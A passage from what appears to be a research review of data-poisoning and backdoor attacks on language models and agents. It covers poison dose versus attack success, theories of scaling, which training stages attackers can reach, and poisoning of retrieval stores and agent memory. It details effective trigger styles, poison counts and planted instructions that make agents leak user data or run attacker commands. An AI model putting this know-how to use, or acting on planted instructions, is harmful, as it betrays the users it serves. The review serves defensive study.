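ASR also depends on the adapter's rank, which sets how many trainable numbers it has and therefore how complicated a change it can make. With 25 poisoned examples, three rank-8 adapters had a mean ASR of 52.8%, while adapters of rank 16 and 32 reached 100%. Accuracy on ordinary prompts was about 96% at every rank, so the lower rank weakened the backdoor without harming the classifier's normal performance. The rank-8 adapters all fell between 51.7% and 55.0%, which is more evidence that a training run can end with an intermediate ASR.

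The same 25 examples gave different results when Lelle changed the model or the trigger. In Llama 3.2 1B, a Meta model, the mean was 71%, but one of the three runs reached only about 27% to 30%. In the original model, a longer trigger made of common words averaged 79%. A claim that 25 examples are enough for a reliable backdoor therefore needs to specify the model, adapter and phrase.

### Where on the curve an experiment looks

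Many experiments measure only one part of the curve. *BackdoorLLM* (2024), a benchmark for attacks on language models, tested an attack that made a model answer harmful requests. It reports that raising the number of poisoned examples from 100 to 400 increased success on triggered requests only from 82.7% to 87.9%, with little gain after 200. Most of the rise had already happened by 100 examples, so the small gain doesn't mean that the amount of poison hardly matters.

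*TARE* (Xu, Xu and Zhu, 2026), which mainly studies defences for image models, includes a small test that shows the upper part of the rise in success. After training on 50 poisoned documents, Pythia-410M, an open language model, responded to the trigger in about 60% to 79% of tests. With 250 documents, the response rate was close to the maximum, and adding more did not increase it.

The same attack can also produce different curves on different data. *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification* (2025) tested a poison that leaves every training label correct and changes only the style of the text. On IMDB film reviews, the attack succeeded nearly every time at a poison rate of 1% or 2%. On a hate-speech dataset, the success rate rose gradually, from 0 to about 60% as the poison rate went from 0.5% to 10%, with most of the gain before 5%.

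Success followed a different curve in models trained on DNA, which learn to predict the next letters of a genome as a language model predicts words. *Poisoning the Genome* (Koilakos, Mouratidis and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) used a short DNA sequence as the trigger and another fixed sequence as the payload, and counted a success when a model wrote out the payload exactly. None of the triggers worked until poison made up about 0.35% of the data seen so far. For the most easily learned trigger in one model, success then rose from 2% at 0.35% to 14% at 0.42%, passed 80% by about 0.6% and reached 100% by 0.69%.

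Here the whole rise happens within a doubling of the poison rate. However, Koilakos and colleagues kept raising the share of poison during a single training run, so later points had both more poison and more training, and the curve can't separate the two. One of their triggers never worked in the second model at any dose they tried, so it showed no threshold. That model processes DNA in blocks of six letters, and the trigger ended in one of the most common blocks. The model had learned too much from normal data about what usually follows that block.

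### A theory of damage to clean performance

Two recent theories describe how the effect of poison grows with its amount. They predict different quantities, and neither is about agents.

In their pretraining runs, Halder and colleagues found that damage to a model's ordinary performance was roughly proportional to ε^*a*, where ε is the poison rate and the exponent *a* was generally not a whole number. They measured damage as the relative increase in perplexity on clean text, so their theory to explain this power law doesn't predict attack success.

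That was unexpected, because the simplest argument gives *a* = 2:

1. Training on clean data brings the model to a point where its error on clean data is as low as it can get.
2. A small amount of poison shifts the model's parameters by a distance proportional to ε.
3. The error is flat at its lowest point, like the bottom of a bowl, so a small shift raises it in proportion to the square of the distance, ε².

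The proof covers any model whose error changes smoothly with the poison rate. Halder and colleagues got a different exponent from a less smooth case, using heavy-tailed data, where rare and very large values carry much of the information. In their data, the chance that a value exceeds *t* is *t*^(−*q*), so a smaller *q* makes extreme values more likely.

They built a regression on such data that clips every value at a ceiling τ. A higher ceiling keeps more of the rare information but gives each poisoned example more influence. The best ceiling balances these two effects and changes with the poison rate. The result then depends on how much data there is for each feature the regression has to learn.

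If each feature has only a few examples, there is hardly any clean data to outweigh a poisoned one. The poison rate ε determines how many features are affected, and each affected feature has an error of about τ², where τ is the ceiling. The total extra error has the form *K*τ^(−*q*) + *C*ετ², where *K* and *C* are constants. With the ceiling that minimizes this error, it is proportional to ε^(*q*/(*q*+2)).

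If data are ample, every feature has many clean examples and some poisoned ones. The clean examples dilute the poison, so it adds only about ετ to the error before squaring. The total squared error is then proportional to (*A*τ^(−(*q*−1)) + *B*ετ)², where *A* and *B* are constants, and its minimum over τ is proportional to ε^(2−2/*q*).

| Setting | Damage is proportional to | Effect of going from 1% to 4% poison, if *q* = 2 |
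| --- | --- | --- |
| Smooth error | ε² | 16 times the damage |
| Heavy tail, ample data | ε^(2−2/*q*) | 4 times |
| Heavy tail, few examples per feature | ε^(*q*/(*q*+2)) | Twice |

None of these curves has a threshold. With few examples per feature, the curve is steepest at the start, so the first poisoned examples do the most harm. Simulations of the regression matched both heavy-tail exponents. Applying the theory to language models is more speculative, and Halder and colleagues only hypothesize that stopping training after a limited time has the same effect as clipping. In their real pretraining runs, the exponent varied with model size and training length, which the theory allows for but doesn't predict in detail.

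### A theory of the attacker's budget

*Why Backdooring Neural Networks Is So Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) predicts attack success for a model simple enough to solve exactly. The model separates two bell-shaped clouds of data points. The attacker takes a fraction π of one cloud (the poison rate within that class), moves those points a distance α in a fixed direction, and gives them the other cloud's label. The direction is the trigger, and α is its strength. In an image, a larger α would mean a more visible mark.

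The budget curve is the weakest trigger that achieves a chosen ASR at a given poison rate. Its shape depends on whether the model can learn new features:

- A linear model can only tilt the line between the clouds. The poison tilts it by an amount proportional to πα, and a triggered point lies a further α along the trigger direction. The effect is proportional to πα², so the trigger strength needed is proportional to π^(−1/2).
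- A model that learns features builds a detector for the trigger. The detector's sensitivity grows as πα² and it responds to the square of the trigger, so the effect is proportional to πα⁴. The strength needed is proportional to π^(−1/4).

An attacker with a hundredth of the poison must therefore make the trigger ten times as strong against the linear model, but only about 3.2 times as strong against the model that learns features. On data modelled on handwritten digits, with 1% poison and the same trigger, the attack succeeded 15% of the time against the linear model and 97% of the time against the feature-learning model.

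For a rare poison and a strong trigger, the success rate of the feature-learning model is

ASR = Φ(−*S* + ((1 + 2*S*²)/*S*) × *r*/(4 + *r*)), with *r* = πα⁴*T*⁴

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, *S* is how far apart the clouds are relative to their width, and *T* converts the trigger's strength into the same units. Success rises smoothly with the amount of poison, from the ordinary error rate to a ceiling just below 100%. With a fixed trigger and *S* = 1.5, a value Seddik and Seddik use, the formula predicts that raising ASR from 10% to 90% takes about fifty times as much poison. For the classifier and the DNA model, a similar rise took two to five times as much. The theory may explain why a small amount of poison can be effective, but it doesn't explain why success rose so steeply in those experiments.

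Seddik and Seddik also offer their result as a mechanism for the near-constant poison count that Souly and colleagues found, but it explains that finding only partly. If the poison count stays fixed while the clean data grow a hundredfold, the poison rate falls to a hundredth, and under the formula, the trigger must still be 3.2 times as strong. Souly and colleagues needed no stronger trigger for larger datasets, and it isn't obvious what a "stronger" phrase would be. The theory was tested on synthetic data and image datasets, so whether it applies to text remains open.

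### How measurement makes or hides a threshold

Some of the disagreement about thresholds comes from how researchers measure success. The simplest example is the spacing between the amounts of poison they test. Souly and colleagues saw no backdoor at 100 poisoned documents and a working one at 250, but trained no models in between. Their results fit a sudden jump at, say, 180 documents as well as a steady rise from 100 to 250.

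A gradual rise in success can look like a threshold when results are scored as pass or fail. The classifier's averages climb steadily from 31%, but under the 90% rule from the Qwen3-4B runs, every poison count from 15 to 22 would fail and 23 and 24 would pass, putting the threshold at 23. A pass mark of 50% would put it at 19.

Averaging across training runs can make a sudden jump look gradual. Suppose the backdoor in each run either always works or never works, and the number of poisoned examples at which it starts working varies evenly between 750 and 2,000 across runs. At 1,375 examples, the backdoor always works in half the runs and never works in the other half. The average success rate is therefore 50%, and it rises in a straight line between 750 and 2,000 examples, even though no single model has a backdoor that works half the time. To distinguish this from a real gradual rise, a study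 has to publish the results of individual runs, or at least their spread.

How a model picks its output also matters. Pallakonda and colleagues, in their 161 runs, and Lelle both used greedy decoding, in which the model always gives its most probable output. If poison raises a two-answer classifier's probability of "harmless" for a certain prompt from 45% to 55%, the classifier switches from never answering "harmless" to always answering it. Because different prompts switch at different doses, the share of prompts that have switched can still rise gradually, which would explain the partly successful adapters.

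Pass@k has the opposite effect because it counts a success if any of k attempts produces the payload. With 32 independent attempts, a 1% chance per attempt becomes about 27.5%, and a 10% chance becomes about 97%. A backdoor that greedy decoding would miss completely can therefore look substantial, and a model that produces the payload on one attempt in ten scores almost the same as one that always produces it. As the dose increases, Pass@32 rises and levels off earlier than the single-attempt success rate for the same models, and it can hide the dose at which the backdoor becomes reliable.

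These figures also assume that every prompt has the same chance of producing the payload. If the payload always appears for 1% of prompts and never for the rest, the average chance per attempt is still 1%, but Pass@32 is also 1%. For the same reason, one can't calculate the rate per attempt from a published Pass@32. A Pass@32 of 0%, which Hu and colleagues found with 250 poisoned documents, is more informative because 32 attempts give the payload far more opportunities to appear than a single greedy answer does.

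### One training run and the average of many

If there were a sharp threshold, the finished model from any one training run would either ignore the trigger or nearly always obey it. The evidence for this is weak, because a backdoor can be partly learned. Lelle's adapters stopped at success rates of about a third or a half, the DNA model passed through intermediate rates as it trained, and one of the four Qwen3-4B models described earlier ended at 23.1%.

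How sharply mean ASR over many runs rises depends on how much more poison takes the attack from rarely working to usually working, and that increase is better measured as a ratio than as a difference. In the small classifier, going from 15 to 23 poisoned examples, an increase of about half, raises mean ASR from 31% to 92%. If a filter removed half of a 24-example attack on that classifier, mean ASR would fall from 94% to somewhere between the 2% seen at 10 examples and the 31% seen at 15. In the 7-billion-parameter version, halving a 10-example attack would lower it from 85% to 26%. Both curves are steep enough for a partial filter to help a lot, provided the attacker has only just enough poison.

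An attacker usually gets one run, because the developer trains the final model once. Near the middle of the curve, that run is about as likely to fail as to succeed. An attacker who can place more poison than the average run requires has good reason to do so, even if the average success rate has nearly stopped rising, because the extra poison guards against an unlucky run.

A developer who tests a suspicious dataset by training a single model faces the same odds. If half of all runs would learn the backdoor, a single run would still come out clean half the time, so one clean result is weak evidence of safety. Even three clean results in a row would occur one time in eight. The minimum of 750 examples is uncertain for the same reason. If a certain combination had a 10% chance of installing the backdoor, four runs would miss it about two times in three. Failures at many neighbouring counts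 make a much lower minimum unlikely for that model and payload. However, 750 is only the count at which Pallakonda and colleagues first saw an ASR of 90%, so a model trained on slightly fewer poisoned examples may still upload a user's credentials some of the time.

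## How does the stage of training an attacker can reach change the odds?

An attacker who can add examples to a developer's fine-tuning data may need only about a hundred of them to backdoor an agent, while one who can only post on the web may need hundreds of thousands of documents. The experiments behind these figures also differ in their models, payloads and definitions of success, so the stage of training may explain only part of the gap.

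### Four entry points

Poisoning public web text requires the least access, since anyone can publish a page. But the attacker can't choose which pages the developer keeps or control the post-training that follows.

Attackers can also poison training data while developers are collecting examples of agents at work. A developer can have a large model (the teacher) carry out tasks, instead of paying people to demonstrate them, and then train a smaller model (the student) on the records. Each record, or trace, contains what the teacher saw and did at each step. An attacker who controls a web page or tool that the teacher uses can plant instructions there, and if the teacher follows them, its mistake becomes a training example. Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) call this environment poisoning in *Malice in Agentland*. The attacker doesn't need direct access to the dataset, but must control something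 the teacher uses and get the teacher to follow the planted instructions.

An attacker with more access can supply fine-tuning examples directly, for instance by posing as a data vendor. An attacker who publishes a whole dataset or trained model for others to build on has the most access, because they control everything in it. Uploading a model is about as easy as posting a web page, so the hard part is getting a developer to use it.

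### From web text to a working agent

Hu and colleagues studied the attacker with the least access. They trained models with 0.6 billion, 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters from scratch, each on the same 100 billion tokens of web text. Poison made up 0.1% of the text, or about 500,000 documents of roughly 200 tokens each, scattered at random.

Hu and colleagues then put every model through three steps of clean post-training. They fine-tuned each model on more than 140,000 examples of terminal commands, general questions and safe replies, then trained it on about 9,400 pairs of better and worse answers. Finally, they used reinforcement learning on 200 command-line tasks, rewarding the model for commands that worked. They repeated the whole process three times for each combination of model and trigger.

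The two triggers were the file path containing a company's name and a string of rare characters that the attacker would have to plant. The table gives the results for poison written as ordinary prose. Pass@1 is the share of single attempts that contained the download command, averaged over about 1,000 prompts.

| Trigger | Model size | Pass@32, mean of three runs | Lowest and highest run | Pass@1, mean of three runs |
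| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| File path | 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.5% and 30.6% | 0.7% |
| File path | 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 24.4% and 83.5% | 10.9% |
| File path | 4 billion | 92.7% | 87.9% and 96.7% | 50.9% |
| Rare string | 0.6 billion | 2.1% | 0.0% and 3.6% | 0.1% |
| Rare string | 1.7 billion | 4.0% | 0.3% and 9.4% | 0.4% |
| Rare string | 4 billion | 10.5% | 3.8% and 20.0% | 1.8% |

The largest model issued the attacker's command on about half of single attempts when a request contained the path. A language model checked a sample of commands and judged that 98.5% of those produced by the file-path trigger, and 93.7% of those produced by the rare string, would download and run the attacker's script as written.

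With the rare string, only 10.5% of prompts produced the payload in any of 32 attempts. If every prompt had a 1.8% chance on each attempt, about 44% would have produced it at least once. Among the prompts that did produce it, roughly one attempt in six contained the payload. An attacker therefore gains more from many users making different requests than from one user repeating the same request.

### Why the file path did better

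Hu and colleagues tested the two triggers on different requests, so the gap between 92.7% and 10.5% is hard to interpret. The file path appeared in requests to set something up, at least some of which mentioned a remote set-up script, so the payload, downloading and running a script, was a natural response. For the rare string, they used tasks such as checking files and logs and discarded any that involved downloading or installing, so the payload was a much stranger response.

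The controls also differed between the two triggers. Models trained without poison never produced the payload, even when the prompt contained a trigger. When Hu and colleagues removed the rare string from its test prompts, the poisoned models produced the payload on at most 0.06% of attempts. They report no equivalent test for the file path, which would combine the same set-up requests with another company's path. Some of the 92.7% may therefore come from models that answer any set-up request with the attacker's command. Such a backdoor would be easier to notice, though just as harmful to a user who triggered it.

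After fine-tuning, the trigger worked about as well with paths that were not in the poison (92.0% Pass@32) as with paths that were (92.2%). An attacker who knows only the name of the target company could therefore use this trigger.

Boisvert and colleagues compared triggers more cleanly by keeping the tasks the same. They fine-tuned web-browsing agents on data that was 5% poison. A readable trigger about 100 tokens long had an attack success rate (ASR) of 98.2%, while one of the same length made of random-looking codes had an ASR of 8.4%. At 25% poison, the random-looking trigger still reached only 59.0%. This supports the idea that models learn natural triggers more easily, whatever the effect of the set-up requests.

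### Why the backdoor appears after clean training

Right after pretraining, most of Hu and colleagues' models rarely produced the payload. With the file-path trigger, the 1.7-billion-parameter model's mean Pass@32 rose from 2.9% before fine-tuning to 55.9% after. The fine-tuning data was clean, so the model can't have learned the attacker's command from it.

After pretraining alone, a model only continues text. It has not been trained on the format in which an agent receives requests and returns commands, so it seldom gives a usable command, and it scored about zero on an ordinary command-line test. But it may already have learned from the poisoned data to associate a certain path with a certain command. Fine-tuning then teaches it to answer requests with commands, and that association influences which command it gives.

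The format isn't always necessary. Of the three largest models with the file-path trigger, one reached a Pass@32 of 85.0% immediately after pretraining, while the lowest reached 1.3%. After fine-tuning, all three were above 83%.

The remaining steps had little effect on the most reliable backdoors. For the largest model and the file path, mean Pass@32 was 92.0% after fine-tuning, 91.3% after training on pairs of answers and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. But reinforcement learning weakened some of the less reliable backdoors. For the rare string, for example, the rate fell from 13.8% to 10.5%.

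A developer who tests a newly pretrained model for this kind of backdoor could easily miss it. Standard benchmarks don't reveal it either, since the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% and the clean one 58.3%. It is also impossible to tell from these measurements how much fine-tuning weakened the backdoor, because there was no reliable way to measure its strength beforehand.

### Stating the rule or demonstrating it

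The attacker doesn't know the format of the developer's post-training data, and this affects which kind of poison works. Hu and colleagues spread their fake transcripts over 32 publicly known chat formats, leaving out the one the finished agent would use. The prose that stated the rule had no chat format and took the form of forum answers, software change notes and similar documents.

On the largest model with the file path, Pass@32 was 92.7% for prose and 3.2% for transcripts. The gap was proportionally wider in Pass@1, at 50.9% for prose and 0.1% for transcripts. With the rare string, transcripts had a Pass@32 of 0.0%.

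Hu and colleagues suggest that transcripts teach the model a way of replying, which clean conversations then overwrite. They suggest that prose teaches it something closer to a fact, which nothing in the clean data contradicts. This is plausible, but the prose documents had 50 styles and the transcripts only 20, so the greater variety may have helped. In either case, an attacker who can't see the developer's format can partly compensate by writing poison that doesn't depend on it.

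### What happens with less poison

Pretraining the largest model took four and a half days on 16 Nvidia H200 chips, so Hu and colleagues could test each lower dose only once. They used prose poison and the rare string.

| Poison rate | Poisoned documents | Pass@32 | Pass@1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | About 500,000 | 20.0% | 3.96% |
| 0.01% | 50,000 | 0.8% | 0.04% |
| 0.0005% | 2,500 | 1.4% | 0.07% |

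The first row comes from the best of the three full-dose runs. Cutting the poison tenfold reduced Pass@32 by a factor of 25 relative to that run, and by a factor of about 5 relative to the worst of the three, which scored 3.8%. The drop is probably real, but its size depends heavily on chance variation between runs.

Hu and colleagues attribute the small rise in the last row, from eight prompts to fourteen out of 1,000, to chance. Without the trigger, neither model produced the payload on any of these tasks, so a trace of the backdoor did survive with only 2,500 documents. A trace this small would matter mainly to an attacker who can show agents the trigger thousands of times, since it works on about 7 attempts in 10,000.

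The dataset was 100 billion tokens in all three runs, so the number of poisoned documents and their share fell together. The runs can't show which of the two mattered.

### Does this contradict the near-constant count?

Hu and colleagues also trained models on datasets of 15 billion, 40 billion and 100 billion tokens, sized to match the models. In these runs, 250 documents never produced a working backdoor. With 2,500 documents, the smallest model had a Pass@32 of 0.1% for the rare string, and both the smallest and middle models had 0.0% for the file path.

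None of this contradicts the finding that the required number of poisoned documents hardly depends on the amount of clean data. These runs don't test it, because no two of them use the same model, trigger and number of poisoned documents and differ only in the clean text.

In the closest comparison, which used the rare string, the 1.7-billion-parameter model reached 20.8% after training on 50,000 poisoned documents among 40 billion tokens. When the same model trained on 100 billion tokens with ten times as many poisoned documents, and so four times the poison rate, it averaged 4.0% and never exceeded 9.4%. The 100-billion-token runs should have produced the higher figure, whether the count or the rate matters. Chance is the simplest explanation, since the 20.8% comes from a single run, but the longer training on clean text may also have contributed.

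The runs suggest that a command is harder to plant than gibberish. Documents in the gibberish experiment were about eight times as long as Hu and colleagues', so 250 of them contained roughly as much text as 2,500 of theirs. Even with similar amounts of text, the gibberish attack worked and the command attack nearly always failed. Some of the difference may come from post-training, which only the command had to persist through.

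### Poisoning the fine-tuning data

An attacker who can reach the fine-tuning data needs far less poisoned data. Boisvert and colleagues trained agents to do customer service through tools, using the τ-Bench benchmark, and to browse the web, using WebArena. The payload was a call that sent private information about the user, or the user's goal, to the attacker's server. Their attack success rate (ASR) is the share of test tasks in which the agent made that call.

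The attacker knows what the agent's observations look like and which actions it can take, but has no access to the model. For the browsing agents, Boisvert and colleagues copied ordinary examples, inserted a trigger into the web page and replaced the correct action with the payload. They kept the original beside each poisoned copy so the model could contrast examples with and without the trigger.

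| Agent | Poisoned examples | Share added to the clean data | ASR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Customer service | 40 | 1% | 0% |
| Customer service | 80 | 2% | 1.0% |
| Customer service | 100 | 2.5% | 97.1% |
| Web browsing | 225 | 0.5% | Above zero |
| Web browsing | 454 | 1% | 99.1% |

When the number of examples rose from 80 to 100, the attack on the customer-service agent went from almost never working to almost always working, a much sharper jump than the two- to fivefold increases seen in other experiments. Boisvert and colleagues ran three trials of each τ-Bench experiment. If those trials repeated the test but not the training, chance variation in training could explain some of the jump. Pallakonda and colleagues saw large differences between otherwise identical runs, which suggests this is possible.

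The attack succeeded more often in the larger models than in the smallest one. With 200 poisoned examples, the attack success rate was 47.0% in a model with 3 billion parameters and about 99.7% in models with 7, 14 and 32 billion. The larger models were also better at the customer-service tasks, so a developer would have had good reason to choose one.

### Poisoning the teacher's surroundings

Boisvert and colleagues then tested an attacker with no access to the dataset. In the customer service setting, the attacker controlled one tool and put instructions to leak the user's details in its output. In the browsing setting, the attacker hid instructions in web pages. The teacher model sometimes followed these instructions, and its traces went into the training data.

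The browsing traces also had to pass two checks. One language model described the goal the teacher seemed to be pursuing, and another judged whether the trace made sense for that goal. Even so, 1,242 poisoned examples ended up in a dataset of about 54,000, or 2.3% of the total. In the customer service dataset, 200 of the 4,000 examples (5%) were poisoned.

After training, the student carried out the attacker's instructions in 100% of customer-service tasks and about 92% of browsing tasks. However, the trigger at test time was the same planted text that had fooled the teacher, so the attacker has to put it in front of the finished agent again. Such text can also work as an ordinary prompt injection, without any poisoning. Boisvert and colleagues found that the injection alone succeeded 17% of the time in customer service and 41% in browsing, so poisoning made an attack that already worked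 sometimes far more reliable. The best comparison would be a student trained on clean traces, because training also makes an agent better at calling tools, including the attacker's.

For the 7-billion-parameter customer-service model, 200 examples worked about equally well whether the attacker inserted them directly or got the teacher to produce them (99.7% and 100%). The route seems to matter little once the examples are in the dataset. But an attacker who goes through the teacher loses control over how many get in. To fill 5% of a dataset, the attacker has to plant text in a tool or on pages that the teacher uses often.

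### Publishing a model or dataset

Someone who releases a trained model can use as much poison as they like. Boisvert and colleagues took customer-service models whose fine-tuning data was 50% poison and trained them further on 1,000 to 5,000 clean examples, as a developer might after downloading the model. The attack success rate stayed above 90%. For browsing models, they started with 25% poison in the training data and continued with a clean version of the same data, and the rate stayed at 100%.

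This looks inconsistent with Souly and colleagues' finding that a long run of clean examples nearly eliminated a backdoor in Llama. The share of poisoned data may explain the difference, since 25% to 50% is far more than most attackers could slip into someone else's data. The type of clean data may matter too. In the customer-service experiment, only 70 of the clean examples came from a similar task (airline bookings), and the rest were general tool calls.

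Coding agents face the same risk. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft study, describes how poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints (saved copies of a model) can lead a coding agent to run an attacker's code. An attacker who does the training can also match the conditions in which the victim will use the model. The training material for the attack in *Kerkoporta* (2026) included about 2,400 coding tasks that a larger model had solved in Claude Code, a widely used coding agent. Hu and colleagues' attacker, by contrast, had to write poison without knowing the agent's format.

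An attacker with direct access to a model's weights may not need poisoned data. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) reports that changing fewer than ten neurons can plant a short payload in a capable agent model. The technique, called Lazarus, requires no retraining (Pogorelec, 2026, *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*). But the edits leave evidence in the weights, and Microsoft found that leading AI agents could identify them.

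An attacker who publishes a dataset or model still has to attract users, and poisoned data can attract them by improving the models trained on it. In *Thought-Transfer*, Chaudhari, Rathbun and colleagues (2026) altered the worked reasoning in datasets that developers use to train models to solve problems step by step, but left every question and correct final answer unchanged. Models trained on this data gave the response the attacker wanted, such as recommending a particular product, more than 70% of the time on topics that the dataset didn't cover. Their scores on mathematics and science benchmarks also rose by 10% to 15%. A developer who went by benchmark results would be inclined to train on the poisoned dataset rather than do no extra training. The most popular dataset of this kind that Chaudhari and colleagues list gets about 76,000 downloads a month.

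### How far access substitutes for volume

An attacker with access to fine-tuning data needs far fewer poisoned examples than one who poisons web text. The successful attacks used 100 examples in fine-tuning data and about 500,000 documents in web text, a factor of 5,000. Because the fine-tuning collection was smaller, the poison made up a larger share of it, 2.5% compared with 0.1%. People may also inspect a smaller collection more closely.

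The factor of 5,000 is a poor estimate of how much access alone helps, because far fewer than 500,000 documents might have been enough. Results also vary widely within a single stage. Boisvert and colleagues exceeded a 90% attack success rate with 100 fine-tuning examples, while Pallakonda and colleagues needed at least 750. None of these studies measured the effect of stage directly by putting the same payload into the same model at two different stages.

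There are still good reasons to expect access to a later stage of training to help. Fine-tuning examples can show the agent's exact format, so the attacker doesn't have to rely on a rule learned from prose carrying over. Fewer stages of clean training follow, and developers often go through fine-tuning data several times, which repeats the poison.

An attacker who controls training also depends less on luck. Someone who posts documents on the web has to accept the result of the developer's single training run, while someone who publishes a model can train several, test them and release the one in which the attack works best.

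An attacker who releases a poisoned model depends on people choosing to use it, because it affects only those who download it and whatever they build from it. Poisoned web text can enter any model whose developer collects the page, including models from companies that would never build on a stranger's work. An attacker targeting a particular company may gain nothing from either a few documents on the open web or a perfect backdoor in a model that the company never uses.

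## How much does it take to poison what an agent retrieves or remembers?

An attacker who gets a document into an agent's retrieval store, or a note into its memory, only needs the agent to read it at the right moment. No developer has to train on it. Pallakonda and colleagues saw no working backdoor with fewer than 750 poisoned training examples, but a single planted text can mislead an agent that looks things up. Adding texts beyond the first handful often has no further effect.

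### A fixed number of places

Most agents search a retrieval store by similarity. An embedding model converts each document and the agent's query into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The search program then passes the agent only the few documents whose lists are closest to the query's.

Suppose an agent reads the five highest-scoring documents for each query. A user asks about refunds, and the five best clean documents score 0.84, 0.81, 0.79, 0.76 and 0.72. An attacker adds a document that scores 0.78, which takes fourth place and pushes out the one at 0.72. A second poisoned document with the same score pushes out the one at 0.76. A third has no effect, because three clean documents still score higher and the first two poisoned documents already fill the other two places.

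If the agent reads *k* documents, and *c* clean ones score above the poison, then *M* poisoned documents with equal scores fill this many places:

min(*M*, *k* − *c*)

That is the smaller of the two numbers. Each poisoned document takes one more place until the attacker reaches the limit, after which adding documents has no effect. To get past the limit, the attacker needs poison that scores higher. Five documents scoring 0.85 would fill all five places.

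Clean documents protect the agent only if they are relevant to the question. Adding a million documents on other subjects would change nothing, because they would all score below 0.72, but a single new document about refunds that scored 0.80 would displace a poisoned one from the results. The poison rate is therefore a poor guide to how well such an attack will work.

### Five texts among millions

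The best-known early result comes from *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2025), which tested attacks on retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a model looks up documents before it answers. The researchers used models from 2023, such as PaLM 2 and GPT-4. They took 100 factual questions from each of three collections, chose a wrong answer to each question, and added five texts per question to the document store. Their attack success rate (ASR) is the share of these questions on which the model's reply contained the chosen wrong answer.

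With PaLM 2, the attack succeeded 97% of the time in a store of 2.7 million texts, 99% in one of 5.2 million and 91% in one of 8.8 million. The attacker couldn't read the store, query PaLM 2 or examine the embedding model. Success rates were similar when the attacker had the embedding model's parameters, at 97%, 94% and 90%.

Zou and colleagues also tested the same questions on a store of 21 million Wikipedia passages, where the poison for each question made up about one passage in four million. The attack success rates for the three sets of questions were 95%, 100% and 94%. For the first set, the success rate barely changed even though this store was nearly eight times as large as the earlier one.

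The system read five texts per question, the same number the attacker planted. Success rose with the number planted up to five, then levelled off. When the researchers kept five poisoned texts but let the model read more than five, success fell because the extra texts were clean. Both results follow from the formula if the poisoned texts nearly always score above the clean ones.

*AgentPoison* (Chen, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) attacked agents in particular and reported an average success rate of at least 80% with poison making up less than 0.1% of the memory or knowledge base. The attacker plants false examples and uses a trigger, which has to appear in the user's request, to make the search rank them highly. The 80% figure doesn't separate retrieving the examples from acting on them. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (Torres, Shrestha and Misra, 2026) objects that this attacker has direct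 access to the memory, which an outsider normally wouldn't have.

When Zou and colleagues tried their attack on an agent that planned its own searches, the attack success rate on the three sets of questions fell to 72%, 58% and 52%. They don't explain the drop. One possible reason is that the agent wrote its own search queries, so a text made to resemble the user's question might rank lower. Another is that the agent could search again after a poisoned result. The agent could only search and answer, so these figures still measure wrong answers rather than harmful actions.

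### One rule among sixty

*Knowledge Base Poisoning Attacks and Defense for Policy-Aware LLM-RAG Framework* (Solanki, Praharaj and colleagues, July 2026) reduced the number of planted texts to one, though with a weaker definition of success. In its military simulation, a language model assigns drones, ground vehicles and a robot to guard a set of gates. Before each decision, the model reads the three most relevant of 60 policy rules.

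The attacker can add rules and knows the embedding model but doesn't know what the operators will ask, so the poisoned rules have to resemble the whole range of likely commands. A single poisoned rule entered the model's prompt for 17 of 20 test commands. For one command it ranked first by a similarity margin of about 0.012, and for another it ranked third, barely high enough to be included.

With five poisoned rules, or 7.7% of the store, poison filled an average of 2.65 of the three places per command, or about 53 of 60 places across all 20 commands. Clean rules that matched the command better kept the other seven. One rule can take only one place per command, so the first poisoned rule filled an average of 0.85 places. The next four added about 0.45 each, and the average then stayed at about the same level up to 20 poisoned rules, or 25% of the store.

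This curve rises from the first poisoned document, because that document can rank at the top on its own. With training data, success stays near zero until the attacker has placed enough poison. A filter that removes half the poison would make almost no difference to an attacker with 20 rules, since the remaining ten would still fill the available places.

The 7.7% figure applies only to a store of 60 rules. In a store of 6,000, the same five rules would make up less than 0.1%, but they could fill just as many places if none of the added clean rules scored higher.

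The 85% is also specific to this setting. The test commands all concerned gates, vehicles and patrols, so one rule could resemble nearly all of them. People ask a general-purpose assistant about more varied subjects, so one document would probably match a much smaller share of their questions.

Solanki and colleagues counted a mission as a failure if any poisoned rule entered the model's prompt. They describe the attack as corrupting mission decisions, but they don't report how often the poisoned rule changed the model's orders to the drones. The model might have followed the two clean rules in the prompt instead.

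### Retrieving is not acting

A poisoned text has to resemble the query closely enough to be retrieved, and it also has to change how the model responds. Zou and colleagues showed that retrieval alone is rarely enough, using a control in which the planted texts were just copies of the question. The copies made up all five retrieved texts every time, but the model gave the attacker's answer to only 3% of the questions.

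Whether the second condition is met also depends on how many poisoned texts the model reads. When the researchers varied how many of the five texts were poisoned, the success rate rose with the number and became very high once there were more than three. With three or fewer, the model could still answer some questions from the clean texts. So a study that counts a success as soon as one poisoned text gets in, as the military simulation did, may overstate the damage.

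Yang and colleagues tested how often an agent retrieved planted text and acted on it. Before they improved the text, the agent retrieved some form of it on 90% of later tasks with the memory system A-MEM and on 33% with Graphiti. With either system, it acted on about 23% of those retrievals. Later tasks went wrong 21% of the time with A-MEM and 8% with Graphiti, and nearly all of that difference comes from how often the agent retrieved the text.

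Graphiti's low rate may come from how its search works. Graphiti keeps the full record of a session, but its search returns only short facts extracted from that record. In one run that the researchers inspected, the record contained the planted text word for word, but the facts returned to the agent left it out. The number of items returned explains little of the low rate, since Graphiti returns ten per search and A-MEM only five.

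### Notes the agent writes itself

In the experiments on retrieval stores, the attacker could add texts directly. To poison an agent's memory, an attacker usually has to get the agent to write the note, so the attack can fail at one more stage.

Dash and colleagues tested this stage with MPBench, a benchmark of 3,240 attack cases. The table breaks down their averages by type of attack to show where each type fails. It lists how often each agent stored the malicious instruction (their "ASR"), how often a stored instruction influenced a later session, and the product of the two.

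| What the attacker plants | OpenClaw: stored | Used later, if stored | Both | HERMES: stored | Used later, if stored | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A direct instruction to save something | 18% | 44% | 8% | 43% | 86% | 37% |
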